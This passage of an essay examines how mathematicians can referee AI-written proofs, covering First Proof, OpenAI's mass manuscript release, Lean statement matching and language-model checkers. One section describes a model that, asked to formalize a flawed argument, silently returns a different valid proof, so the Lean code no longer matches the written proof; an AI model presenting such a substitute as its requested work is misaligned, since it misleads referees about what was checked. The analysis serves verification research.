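Citations had improved but were still uneven. Referees judged them adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average scores for exposition, so even the best system often produced proofs that referees found hard to read.

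### Why the results don't add up to a track record

ProofCouncil's six passes in June and nine in October can't be combined into a single result of 15 correct submissions out of 19. The two versions shared little more than a name and a method, as the team had replaced the main model. The problems were also different, and the human proofs were allowed to be longer in October. A June pass was an editorial decision, while an October pass was a numerical score, and the October penalty gave systems a reason to leave out doubtful answers. February's solutions can't be added either, since nobody graded them formally or verified how much help the models had.

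For the same reasons, the rise from June to October doesn't measure how much the systems improved, although better models probably account for much of it. Taken alone, nine correct answers out of ten are still compatible with a true success rate as low as about 61 percent, at the 5 percent significance level used earlier for ten out of ten. Each batch also has roughly one problem per field, which gives very little evidence of how reliable a system is in a particular journal's field.

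Results from other people's reruns are even harder to compare. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports that its own system, Ansatz, passed all ten June problems in September, though one answer was only partial. The grading compared the system's conclusions with the published answers and referee summaries, but no panel of experts refereed the proofs, so a bad argument that reached the right conclusion could have passed.

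The experts refereed the June and October batches under favourable conditions. The proofs were short, and the organisers knew that each problem had a solution. They brought several specialists together for two days to read little else. A journal's one referee usually works alone between other duties, often on a longer paper. The organisers also published the referee reports, so others can examine how the experts reached their verdicts.

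The trials also don't show what share of errors a referee would miss. First Proof was designed to test the AI systems, so it didn't include proofs with known errors or mix in human-written proofs.

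## When proofs arrive faster than readers

In June, First Proof needed 30 experts for two days to judge 39 short solutions. No journal can call on that many people for one batch of papers, and better refereeing wouldn't change that. Only a few people can referee a given paper, and an error they miss is usually found only when someone else tries to use the result. Both limits affected human-written papers long before language models could write proofs.

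### Where referees come from

Journals were already short of referees when nearly every submission had a human author. They have coped with growth partly because authors also referee. If each paper needs one referee, and authors referee one paper for each one they submit, the supply of referees keeps up with submissions. A mathematician who has read and adopted an AI-written proof can still referee another paper in return. Someone who submits a proof they don't understand probably can't, so each such paper makes the shortage worse.

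Even a small surplus of submissions builds up. Suppose the specialists in a field have time to referee 100 papers a year and receive 120. After five years the backlog is 100 papers, and a new submission waits a year before anybody starts reading it. Editors could prevent this by rejecting 20 papers a year unread. Or referees could cut the time they spend on each paper from ten hours to eight hours and 20 minutes, and presumably catch fewer errors.

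### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts on the code-sharing site GitHub. An internal model had produced them, and OpenAI grouped them into 372 families of related results, which may include alternative proofs and consequences. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and each selected result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing in ChatGPT Pro.

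Referees say they spend eight to ten hours on a typical paper. At that rate, reading all 722 once would take about 5,800 to 7,200 hours, or three to four years for one person working 1,800 hours a year. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees thought 50 hours per paper was not unusual. At that rate, it would take about 36,000 hours, or 20 years.

The profession could referee these papers within a few weeks if 722 suitable mathematicians each spent ten hours on one, but suitable referees are hard to find. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts connected with his specialty and found only seven relevant to him, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Refereeing those seven at the usual rate would take him 56 to 70 hours, or more than six months at two hours a week.

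Even choosing what to read takes time. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming just to go through the abstracts, which fill about 40 pages.

A journal would shorten the list by asking for quick opinions. At five minutes to half an hour each, opinions on the whole release would take 60 to 361 hours. If three-quarters of the papers failed at that stage, the remaining 180 or so would need about 1,400 to 1,800 hours of refereeing. That is much more manageable, but nobody would have checked the claimed proofs in the other 540 papers, which would still be on GitHub.

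Computer checking could also reduce referees' work. About 42 percent of the main results came with a Lean formalization. If the same share applied to the manuscripts, and referees accepted a formalization as enough to establish correctness, checking the rest would take about 3,400 to 4,200 hours. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Readers would then at least have known which manuscripts most needed their time.

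### What readers have found so far

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some to repair a proof or correct a statement and others to clarify the assumptions.

Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI attributed the discovery to an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. If OpenAI is right, it was still finding serious errors in its own papers a day after publishing them.

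The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4 percent of the release, but that share depends on how many papers anyone had read closely, so it isn't an error rate. If people had read only 100 closely by then, 17 percent of those would have needed changes.

*What the Machine Invented* (2026) looks at 38 of the families in more detail. It lists several prominent proofs that it did not check independently, including one about Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers and one about the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties, a class of geometric objects. It also identifies manuscripts that rely on other unverified manuscripts.

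When manuscripts depend on one another, their results are less secure than they look one at a time. Suppose a theorem needs four manuscripts to be right, including its own, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of being right. The theorem's proof then has only a 66 percent chance of being right. Some journals avoid this problem by refusing papers that depend on a result no journal has accepted, but OpenAI released the whole chain of manuscripts at once.

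Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable, but thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the papers he looked at cited other mathematicians better than before. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him.

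A senior colleague of the Monash University mathematician Melissa Lee tried to read the manuscript on a problem he had long found especially interesting. According to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026), he found it so hard to understand that he would have rejected it immediately as a referee. He was not judging whether the proof is right, but a correct proof does mathematicians little good if the few people able to check it give up reading it.

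Automated reviewers might relieve some of the shortage. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, a tool that uses language models to referee research papers. It found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision. A journal would probably have returned most of these papers for corrections and eventually published them.

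The same work shows why a clean automated report may be only weak evidence that a proof is correct. GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture by Joel Kamnitzer, OSVerify caught a major error, and GPT-6 Pro repaired it. Three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong with the new version. OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. These are showcase examples for one tool, so they don't establish how often it misses errors or raises false alarms.

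### Eighteen reports on the Ten Advances

OpenAI's release of 1 August 2026 contained ten results, few enough for a group of reviewers to cover them all. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. OpenAI estimated that finding all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at its usual prices.

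*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) is the most detailed account of the checking. It examines 18 reports on the ten chapters, as the collection stood on 27 August, and finds no confirmed substantive error remaining in a main result. At the usual eight to ten hours per report, the reviewers would have spent 144 to 180 hours in total, and the $2,000 would have paid them $11 to $14 an hour. Reading a proof carefully may therefore now cost more than finding it.

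The reports vary in depth, and three chapters have only one report each. A reviewer of Chapter 1 independently calculated a constant central to the result, about 0.6044, and got the same value as OpenAI. This agreement is good evidence against some kinds of mistake, but the reviewer did not claim to have derived all the estimates leading up to the constant.

The only objection that seemed to identify a serious error was the reviewers' own mistake. In Chapter 6, players who share quantum states play games many times in parallel. One lemma has a condition on the average probability of losing the remaining games, given that the players have won a certain set of them. In the formula, a bar over the symbol for winning a game changes its meaning to losing.

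Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the reviewers read a condition about winning, which made the lemma look wrong. They withdrew their objection after looking at the typeset page.

A human author could probably have cleared up a mistaken objection in one line. Without such a reply, the objection may circulate for some time, and other people may spend hours on it. So a shortage of competent readers can delay the acceptance of correct proofs as well as the discovery of wrong ones.

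The proof of Ehrhart's volume conjecture in Chapter 8 is still in doubt. The conjecture limits how large a convex body can be if its centre of mass is the only point inside it with whole-number coordinates. Neither report found an error. One recommended minor revisions, while the other recommended major revisions because several analytic steps were too compressed to check independently. Sienicki and Sienicki classify the chapter as "verification incomplete", meaning that the checking hasn't gone deep enough to support a judgement either way. OpenAI's Lean certificate covers the main result, but it doesn't fill in the missing steps of the written argument.

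The auditors are not independent of the reports they assess. They organised the review project and contributed to it, including the mistaken report on Chapter 6, and they used generative AI in preparing the audit. They disclose all this and warn against treating 18 documents as 18 independent reviewers. They also report their own mistake prominently, which counts in their favour. Still, it is safer to use the audit as a guide to what people checked than as confirmation that all ten proofs are correct.

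Other mathematicians publicly criticised the release on different grounds. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports complaints about the company's academic conduct, which don't bear directly on whether the theorems are true. Specialists who worked with the results have provided better independent evidence on that question.

### What it means to use a result

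Within six weeks of the announcement, other researchers had written papers related to at least four of the ten chapters. Sienicki and Sienicki explain how these papers differ in the support they give the originals.

In Chapter 3, OpenAI's model constructed a group that is not sofic, which roughly means that permutations of finite sets cannot approximate it. Francesco Fournier-Facio then used the same criterion to construct other examples. Gabor Kun and Andreas Thom examined how the construction works and derived further non-sofic groups from it. An error in the shared mechanism would probably have caused them trouble, so their success is evidence that it works. But they had no reason to check every sentence of the original chapter.

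Chapter 4 concerns Alain Connes's conjecture that certain infinite groups can be recovered from algebras built out of them. Shuoxing Zhou, working independently at the same time, found two different groups with the same algebra. Zhou's result disproves the conjecture even if OpenAI's proof has a flaw, but it does not establish OpenAI's claim that there is an infinite family of such groups.

A later theorem supports Chapter 7 more directly. The chapter is about the closest vector problem, which is to find the point of a regular grid nearest to a given point. OpenAI showed that even approximating the answer within a factor of n^(1/400) is computationally hard, where n is the dimension. Zhao Song improved the factor to n^(1/8−ε), for any small positive ε. In a million dimensions, the first factor is about 1.035, and the second approaches 5.6 as ε shrinks.

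If it is hard to get within a factor of 5, it is also hard to get within a factor of 1.035. So Song's theorem, if it is correct and rests on the same assumptions, implies OpenAI's. OpenAI's theorem would then be true even if OpenAI's own proof is wrong, provided that Song didn't borrow the faulty step.

By contrast, Jiaxiang Liu's work on Ehrhart's conjecture does not reduce the doubts about Chapter 8. Liu studied which bodies reach the maximum volume. That question is worth answering, but the answer does not show that OpenAI correctly proved the maximum. The online encyclopedia MathWorld has also added the OpenAI results to its entries, but this does not show that anyone has checked them.

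The follow-up papers are also new and need refereeing. Zhou and Liu worked independently of OpenAI's project, but both disclosed help from AI models. Even so, a response to four chapters out of ten is fast by mathematical standards. Several groups studied and used Voevodsky's faulty lemma, yet it went uncorrected for six or seven years.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis says that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. If true, it would tell mathematicians a great deal about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had developed with the company's model Claude.

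He released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. He admitted that he didn't fully understand the proof. In a footnote, he wrote that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense" (Hindustan Times, *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*).

A Claude-assisted proof of the classical Riemann hypothesis passed its first checks in a day, though no referee could have read it. On 21 November the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematical library, jointly certified the statement and proof, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They checked whether the formal statement matches the hypothesis and, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), whether the proof relies on any unproven assumptions. Several separately written programs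 also checked the reasoning.

Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the code to about 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking this version on 26 November and found no errors. Sutherland's independent checks were also favourable.

Human understanding has progressed more slowly. Rubinstein has been using three AI systems to help write an account of the ideas behind the proof. The 22 November version is 265 pages long, and several intermediate results still lack a proof that researchers can readily follow. In early December the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether Alpöge's proof qualifies for its prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

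Another proof, by Alessandro Masullo, became public on the day of Alpöge's announcement. Masullo had worked on the problem for nearly 12 years without AI, and his incomplete draft is about 900 pages long. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that his former doctoral advisor, Brian Conrad, considered the draft credible and criticised Alpöge for releasing a proof he didn't fully understand. Mathematicians were still working through Masullo's draft in late November, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

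At half an hour a page, one careful reading of that draft would take 450 hours, or about 11 weeks of full-time work. Masullo's proof is still unconfirmed, even though he can vouch for his argument and answer questions about it, as journals expect of an author. Meanwhile, the proof that nobody fully understands has passed every reported check. Traditional refereeing was not the faster way to gain confidence in a proof here, but the comparison would be very different if Alpöge had released 250,000 pages of ordinary text, as he jokingly claimed he could.

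### Does it matter if nobody reads them?

Some mathematicians might not worry much about the backlog. They could argue that important results attract readers anyway, and that a wrong proof does little harm if nobody reads it. Many papers written by people also go unread.

The Riemann hypothesis, the Ten Advances and OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, all support the first part of this argument. Within a month of the Navier–Stokes proof, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the written version doesn't match the Lean version, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thought the mismatch was unlikely to invalidate the proof. Few ordinary papers are read this closely so soon.

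But fame can't make a proof readable. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, told NPR that he found it very difficult to extract any understanding from the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Fame also can't attract readers to a proof that a company withholds. In October OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, another of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it.

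Unread proofs are harmless if nobody uses them, but they can cause harm once a few people do. Suppose, for illustration, that a published theorem is false and each person who builds on it has an independent 20 percent chance of noticing. The harm then depends on how many people use the theorem.

A false theorem that has no users misleads nobody. If it has 50 users, somebody will almost certainly notice the error, but on average about four papers will have relied on it by then. If it has three users, there is a 51 percent chance that nobody notices and three more papers rest on a false theorem. Results of moderate interest may therefore be the most dangerous, because they have enough users to spread an error but often too few to catch it.

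Many people cite theorems without opening the proofs. If only 2 percent of users would notice an error, it has a 36 percent chance of going unnoticed by 50 users. The sign error in the October release had spread to two other manuscripts before any outside mathematician cited the first one.

A wrong proof can also do harm even if no one builds on it. A doctoral student may drop a problem because an AI company claims to have solved it. If the proof is wrong, the problem is still open and one fewer person is working on it. Reading the famous results takes up experts' time too. In the 450 hours that Masullo's draft needs, they could referee 45 ordinary papers at ten hours each.

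Journals currently decide which proofs to referee in full mainly by importance. For AI-written proofs, it might be better to spend more of the referees' time on lemmas that a handful of other papers are likely to need, since famous theorems will find readers without a journal's help.

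## What machine checking can replace

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which dates from 1611 and says that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramids in which grocers stack oranges. Hales split the problem into many cases and used a computer to handle them. As Riehl recounts, a panel of 12 referees reported after four years that they were 99 percent certain the proof was correct but could not check all the computer calculations. The full version came to 339 pages and about three gigabytes of computer files.

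Hales was not satisfied with 99 percent certainty and launched a project to rewrite the whole proof so that a proof assistant could check it. Eleven years later, his team had verified it in two such programs, Isabelle and HOL Light. The paper describing the work has 22 authors. Readers who trust those programs no longer have to rely on the panel's judgement.

Hales's referees could at least question an author who understood the proof. Without such an author, a formalization is worth even more.

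### What Lean checks

A referee who receives a Lean formalization should know about four parts of it: the statement, the definitions, the proof and the axioms. The theorem that n(n + 1) is even for every natural number n is simple enough to show what each part does.

The statement takes one line in Lean. It uses the word "even", which needs a definition: a number m is even if m = k + k for some k. This definition uses addition, which has its own definition, and so on down to a few basic notions. Authors take most definitions from Mathlib, where many people have used them, but research papers often need new ones.

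One could prove by induction that n(n + 1) is even for every natural number n. For n = 0, the product is 0, which is 0 + 0. If n(n + 1) = k + k, then (n + 1)(n + 2) = (k + n + 1) + (k + n + 1), so it is even too. An author can leave the routine algebra to automated tools. Lean builds a complete proof from whatever they produce, and a small program called the kernel checks that every inference follows one of Lean's rules, so the author can't skip a step by writing "it is easy to see".

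Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, usually a few standard ones. An author could cheat by adding the theorem itself as an axiom, or by using the placeholder "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof. Both appear in the list, so a referee can spot them in seconds.

This check works the same way whoever wrote the proof. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) considers the general case in which one program finds a proof and a small trusted program, the kernel, checks it. A mistake by the first program can make the check fail, but can't make a false statement pass. The kernel might contain a bug, which is a good reason to run several separately written checkers.

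A perfect check means d = 1 in the earlier formula for the share of accepted papers that are right. Every wrong proof then fails, so the journal doesn't need to know how reliable the submitter or the model is, and a referee doesn't need to pick out key steps or ask about gaps. But all of this applies to the formal statement, which may not match the theorem in the paper.

### Reading the formal statement

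Somebody has to check that the formal statement means the same as the published theorem, a task known as statement matching. This can go wrong even when the mathematics looks trivial. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example based on the equation x + y − n = 0. A textbook defines N as the smallest natural number n for which this equation has no solution in natural numbers x and y. It then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

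Hardly anyone would stop to check that remark. But x = n and y = 0 solve the equation for every n, so there is no n without a solution, and neither N nor r exists.

Lean accepts a formal version anyway. The usual function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers has to return a value for every set, and it returns 0 for the empty set. So N becomes 0, r becomes 1, and the identity holds, as it does for any number. The proof contains no mistake, but the formal theorem is about the number 1, while the textbook's claim is about a number that doesn't exist. A referee could expose the problem by asking for a formal proof that the set isn't empty.

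A condition can also be so strict that almost nothing satisfies it. As an invented example, suppose a paper claims that a function f on the real numbers is bounded whenever f(0) = 0 and |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ |x − y|^(1/2) for all x and y. This is false, because the square root of |x| meets the condition and is unbounded.

Now suppose the formal version has the exponent 2 instead of 1/2. If we divide the interval from 0 to x into n equal pieces, the function changes by at most (|x|/n)² on each piece, and so by at most x²/n in total. Since n can be as large as we like, f(x) must be 0. Lean will accept a proof that every such function is bounded, but the theorem covers only the zero function. Here the referee should ask for a nonzero function that satisfies the hypotheses.

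Eigner and colleagues also recommend translating the formal statement literally back into words and comparing the result with the paper, and rerunning the check after changing one assumption or constant. If the proof still passes without an assumption that the paper calls essential, the formal version never used it.

These tests are particularly worthwhile for AI-written proofs, because a false theorem can get an accepted formalization only if the formal statement doesn't match the claimed theorem. Suppose, again for illustration, that 60 of 100 claimed theorems are true and a model formalizes all 60 correctly, but it also gets Lean to accept misstated versions of four of the 40 false ones. Then 94 percent of the theorems with an accepted formalization are true. If referees catch three of the four mismatches by reading the statements carefully, the share rises to 98 percent.

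Lean doesn't check whether a theorem is new or worth publishing. Adding a formal proof to ProofCouncil's June solution would not have fixed its failure to cite Schwartz's paper, which it adapted. In the forum thread that Blanchard started, Kevin Carlson feared that formalization would soon be the easy part of verifying machine-generated mathematics, and that judging importance would be much harder. The mathematical physicist John Baez predicted that if editors and administrators start to reward formal proofs, people will generate many rigorous proofs of boring results. Journals would then need more quick opinions.

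### The Navier–Stokes proof

The best-known dispute about what a Lean check establishes began on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest, moves under a smooth force, and reaches unlimited speed in a finite time while its energy stays finite. Roughly 10,000 AI agents reached this result in about 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours formalizing and verifying it in Lean. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the Clay Institute's prize.

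The Clay problem has several versions, and OpenAI's result concerns the two in which an outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI states in *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the repository that holds the Lean code, that for every positive viscosity there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever.

The theorem is hard because the force must stay smooth at the moment of breakdown as well as before it. If the force only had to be smooth before the breakdown, the theorem would be easy, because anyone could choose a fluid velocity that blows up and use the equations to work out what force would produce it. A referee doing the statement matching therefore has to confirm that the Lean definitions require smoothness at that moment too.

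Many people took the Lean check as strong support. Quanta Magazine reported that it gave mathematicians confidence in the result, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* argued that nobody now has to take OpenAI's word for the mathematics. The Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem "has apparently been settled". *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reported that independent review was still incomplete later that month, including the check that the Lean statement matches the original problem.

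Bastounis and colleagues, the Cambridge-led team mentioned earlier, agree that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. But they argue that a Lean proof can't show that the written proof is right if the two differ. They compared parts of the two proofs by hand, with help from GPT-6 Astra, and describe two mismatches in detail.

One difference between the written proof, *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes*, and the Lean version is in Lemma 8.6. Given a function F on a torus, which is a square with opposite edges joined, the lemma finds the function whose derivative in a certain direction is F. It bounds the first m derivatives of that function using m + 4 derivatives of F, whereas the corresponding Lean theorem uses m + 5.

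This mismatch is probably harmless. Both versions write F as a sum of waves, one for each pair k of whole numbers. In the written proof, m + 4 derivatives of F limit the size of each wave to a multiple of (1 + |k|)^−(m+4). Taking m derivatives multiplies this bound by at most a multiple of (1 + |k|)^m, and undoing the directional derivative introduces another factor of 1 + |k|. This leaves (1 + |k|)^−3, which has a finite sum over all pairs k. The extra derivative in Lean leaves (1 + |k|)^−4, which also has a finite sum. So the paper's stronger estimate follows, provided its bound on the factor from undoing the directional derivative is right.

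The second mismatch is harder to assess. It occurs in a lemma showing that two solutions of the constructed problem must be the same. The written proof bounds a pressure term using one measure of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean proof uses different inequalities to reach a different bound, which also involves the velocities' gradients. Checking the Lean proof would not reveal an error in the written bound, because the Lean proof never uses that bound. Bastounis and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether the written proof is correct.

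They also explain how such mismatches arise. A model that has to turn a written proof into Lean code revises the code until Lean accepts a proof of the theorem. This process doesn't reward the model for keeping the original argument, and if that argument is wrong, the model has to find another.

One test used a flawed proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that both factors are nonnegative. At x = 0 that product is −1, but the polynomial is 1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When a user asked GPT-6 Astra to write the flawed argument in Lean, it returned a correct proof that used the correct factorization. An author could therefore submit the flawed argument to a journal along with a valid Lean proof of the theorem.

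Mathematicians borrow lemmas and methods from a paper as well as its main theorem, and Lean has not checked a lemma that appears only in the written text. A referee can reasonably accept the main theorem based on a formalization that matches it well, but still has to check the reasoning in the written text if the journal is going to publish it as a proof.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical text, and that the task is harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. They replace x + y − n in the earlier example with more complicated polynomials, for which it may be extremely hard to tell whether N exists. But this result concerns all possible texts, and a referee has only one paper to deal with. An author who uses N has to show that it exists. If the paper doesn't, the referee can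 report a gap without working out whether N exists.

### Riehl's norm

Riehl has proposed a norm to protect the mathematical literature from what she calls "vibe proving". An AI-generated mathematical text would count as a proof only if it came with a computer formalization of all its definitions, theorems and proofs. A proof assistant would have to accept the formalization, and human experts would have to vet both the formalization and the text.

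Few of the recent announcements would meet this standard. Alpöge's short note on the Riemann hypothesis is not a full written proof, and OpenAI formalized fewer than half of the main results in its October release. Even the Navier–Stokes proof would fail on a strict reading, because the Lean code proves different versions of some lemmas.

Buzzard (2025), in *Discussion*, posted Riehl's slide to an online forum for Lean users, where several mathematicians raised objections, including the amount of work formalization takes. Jason Rute called formalization a high bar in many areas of mathematics, since authors may first have to formalize the whole background of their subject. Timothy Chow mentioned two mathematicians who had struggled for days to prove in Lean a fact so simple that its proof would normally be left out of a combinatorics paper.

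This objection is much weaker now than it was in November 2025. Cook (2026) writes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that writing a formal proof was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. But OpenAI formalized its Navier–Stokes result in less than a day. Riehl had cited Buzzard's project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of monumental human effort, and Bastounis and colleagues report that Anthropic has since formalized the theorem in 13 million lines of Lean code. Authors without access to such systems may still find formalization hard, though, and Riehl says the difficulty varies tremendously between subfields.

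Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, suggested a compromise for papers that are too hard to formalize completely. The author would formalize one intricate part of the argument and take some preparatory lemmas as axioms, justifying those lemmas in the traditional way. Riehl agreed that this makes sense in many cases.

Tao's compromise would also help with the false citations that troubled the June referees. The formal proof's list of axioms would include every borrowed result, and the referee could look each one up. They would have to check carefully, because one false axiom can be enough to prove anything.

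Chow initially worried about a double standard, since nobody asks human authors for a formal proof. Riehl replied that the higher standard for AI is deliberate. In her view, there is evidence for a human proof beyond its text, because the author can often supply a missing argument and the theorem is often true even if the written proof has a mistake. This is a good reason to hold a proof that nobody has understood to a higher standard, but a weaker one if a mathematician has worked through the proof and can answer questions about it. When Rute asked about that case, Riehl thought everyone might be happy with an ordinary written proof if the argument was short and simple in retrospect.

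The norm is also hard to apply to older computer-assisted proofs. Doron Zeilberger has long listed his computer, which he calls Shalosh B. Ekhad, as a co-author on papers. Chow once sat on a committee that gave a prize to a proof in which a notebook for Mathematica, a commercial program, was essential. When he tried to run the notebook, he had to email one of the authors for a missing component. He asked whether the norm would mean that this wasn't a real proof. Another participant thought the norm wouldn't apply because it covers only artificially generated text, but Ekhad's papers contain such text. Riehl said she would rather hear from people with more experience of these cases.

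Chow argued that the origin of an argument shouldn't matter if people have checked it properly. That seems right in principle, and it would hold older computer proofs and AI-written proofs to the same test. But a journal with more submissions than referees has to decide which papers must come with more evidence, and Riehl's norm at least gives it a way to do that.

The most serious practical objection is that authors could avoid the norm by lying. Chow pointed out that if admitting to the use of a language model means months of work with a proof assistant, and hiding it has no downside, most people will hide it. Rute had met a mathematician with a PhD who got a key idea for his thesis problem from a language model and didn't want to admit it. This incentive weakens as formalization takes less work. Journals could remove it by asking everyone for the same evidence, but many human authors would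 find that a burden. Baez said he didn't plan to spend any time formalizing results.

### Language models as checkers

A journal that can't get a formalization could ask a language model to look for errors in the written proof. This wouldn't guarantee that the proof is correct, but the model can read every line.

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, try to make written proofs easier for a model to check. The model first rewrites the proof as a set of short modules, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument. It then checks each module separately, taking as given any conclusions the module uses from other modules. Finally, it combines the reports from these checks into a verdict and discards trivial objections.

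They illustrate this with a solution to a competition problem about a set S of numbers. An early step shows that S can't contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma treats this as if it meant that all nonzero members of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. Someone reading the whole solution could easily miss the change. In the rewritten version, the earlier conclusion appears right next to the argument that misuses it, and the model caught the error.

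One test of pseudo-formalization used solutions from First Proof's June batch. It excluded one of the four systems and any solution on which the referees disagreed, leaving 13 flawed proofs and three correct ones. The referees had found 24 distinct errors in these proofs. GPT-5.5 found 54 percent of them when it simply read the proofs and 66 percent with pseudo-formalization. About 77 percent of the errors it reported with pseudo-formalization were real, so it found roughly 16 errors, missed eight and raised five false alarms.

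These results are useful to a referee, but the test is small and probably makes the method look better than it is. It left out solutions on which referees disagreed, which may have removed the most difficult cases. It also included only three correct proofs, so it gives very little evidence of how often the method would reject a good paper. One of the researchers, Mohammed Abouzaid, is also an organiser of First Proof.

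The method did worse on 100 arXiv papers whose authors had later disclosed errors. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, missed roughly 40 percent of the known errors even after eight attempts, whereas it had found around 90 percent on competition problems. It also reported several errors per paper that were not among the known ones.

The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence built a larger test, MathErrataBench (*K2-Horizon*, 2026). It contains 200 preprints, mostly in numerical analysis, with 717 known issues that the team identified mainly from the authors' own corrections. A typical issue is a theorem that claims an error proportional to h⁴ when the formula gives only h³. The team rated 47 issues as serious, meaning roughly that a full repair would require an essentially new proof or greatly weaken the result.

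GPT-6 Astra found 77 percent of all the issues and 45 of the 47 serious ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each found 54 percent of all the issues. On average, the 11 models found 50 percent of the issues in formal results, but only 35 percent of the places where the surrounding text claimed more than the mathematics supports.

But Astra reported about 15 issues per paper, against two to seven for the other models, and the benchmark doesn't penalize extra reports. Across 200 papers, its roughly 3,000 reports identified 555 of the known issues. Some of the rest may describe real errors that the authors never corrected, so these numbers don't give a false-alarm rate. A referee would still have to look at every report. At ten minutes each, 15 reports would take two and a half hours, or about a quarter of the time referees usually spend on a paper.

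That could still be time well spent. In the earlier illustration, a referee who reads 30 percent of a proof closely catches only 24 percent of evenly spread errors. If a checker independently finds 66 percent of them, as in the First Proof test, and the referee correctly judges everything it reports, together they would catch 74 percent. Most of the gain comes from passages the referee would otherwise have accepted unread.

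### When the writer and the checker miss the same errors

The 74 percent figure depends on the referee and the checker missing different errors, which is a risky assumption when both are language models. If the 11 models in MathErrataBench had missed issues independently, multiplying their miss rates would give the expected number missed by all of them, which is less than one of the 717 issues, but all 11 missed the same 72.

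The models may share a defect, or some errors may be hard for anyone to see. Either way, a journal can't treat 11 clean reports as 11 independent opinions. Adding more models does help somewhat. The other ten models together found 90 of the 162 issues that Astra missed.

Machine checking is less useful if the same model writes and checks the proof. Suppose a model's drafts contain 100 errors, and it removes the 77 it can find before submission. If the journal then runs the same model, it will mostly be looking for errors it has already missed, so a clean report will be little evidence that the proof is correct. If the other ten models do as well as they did on the issues Astra missed, they would find about 13 of the remaining 23. This is a rough guess, because the benchmark uses corrections to researchers' preprints, and the errors left in an AI-written proof may be different.

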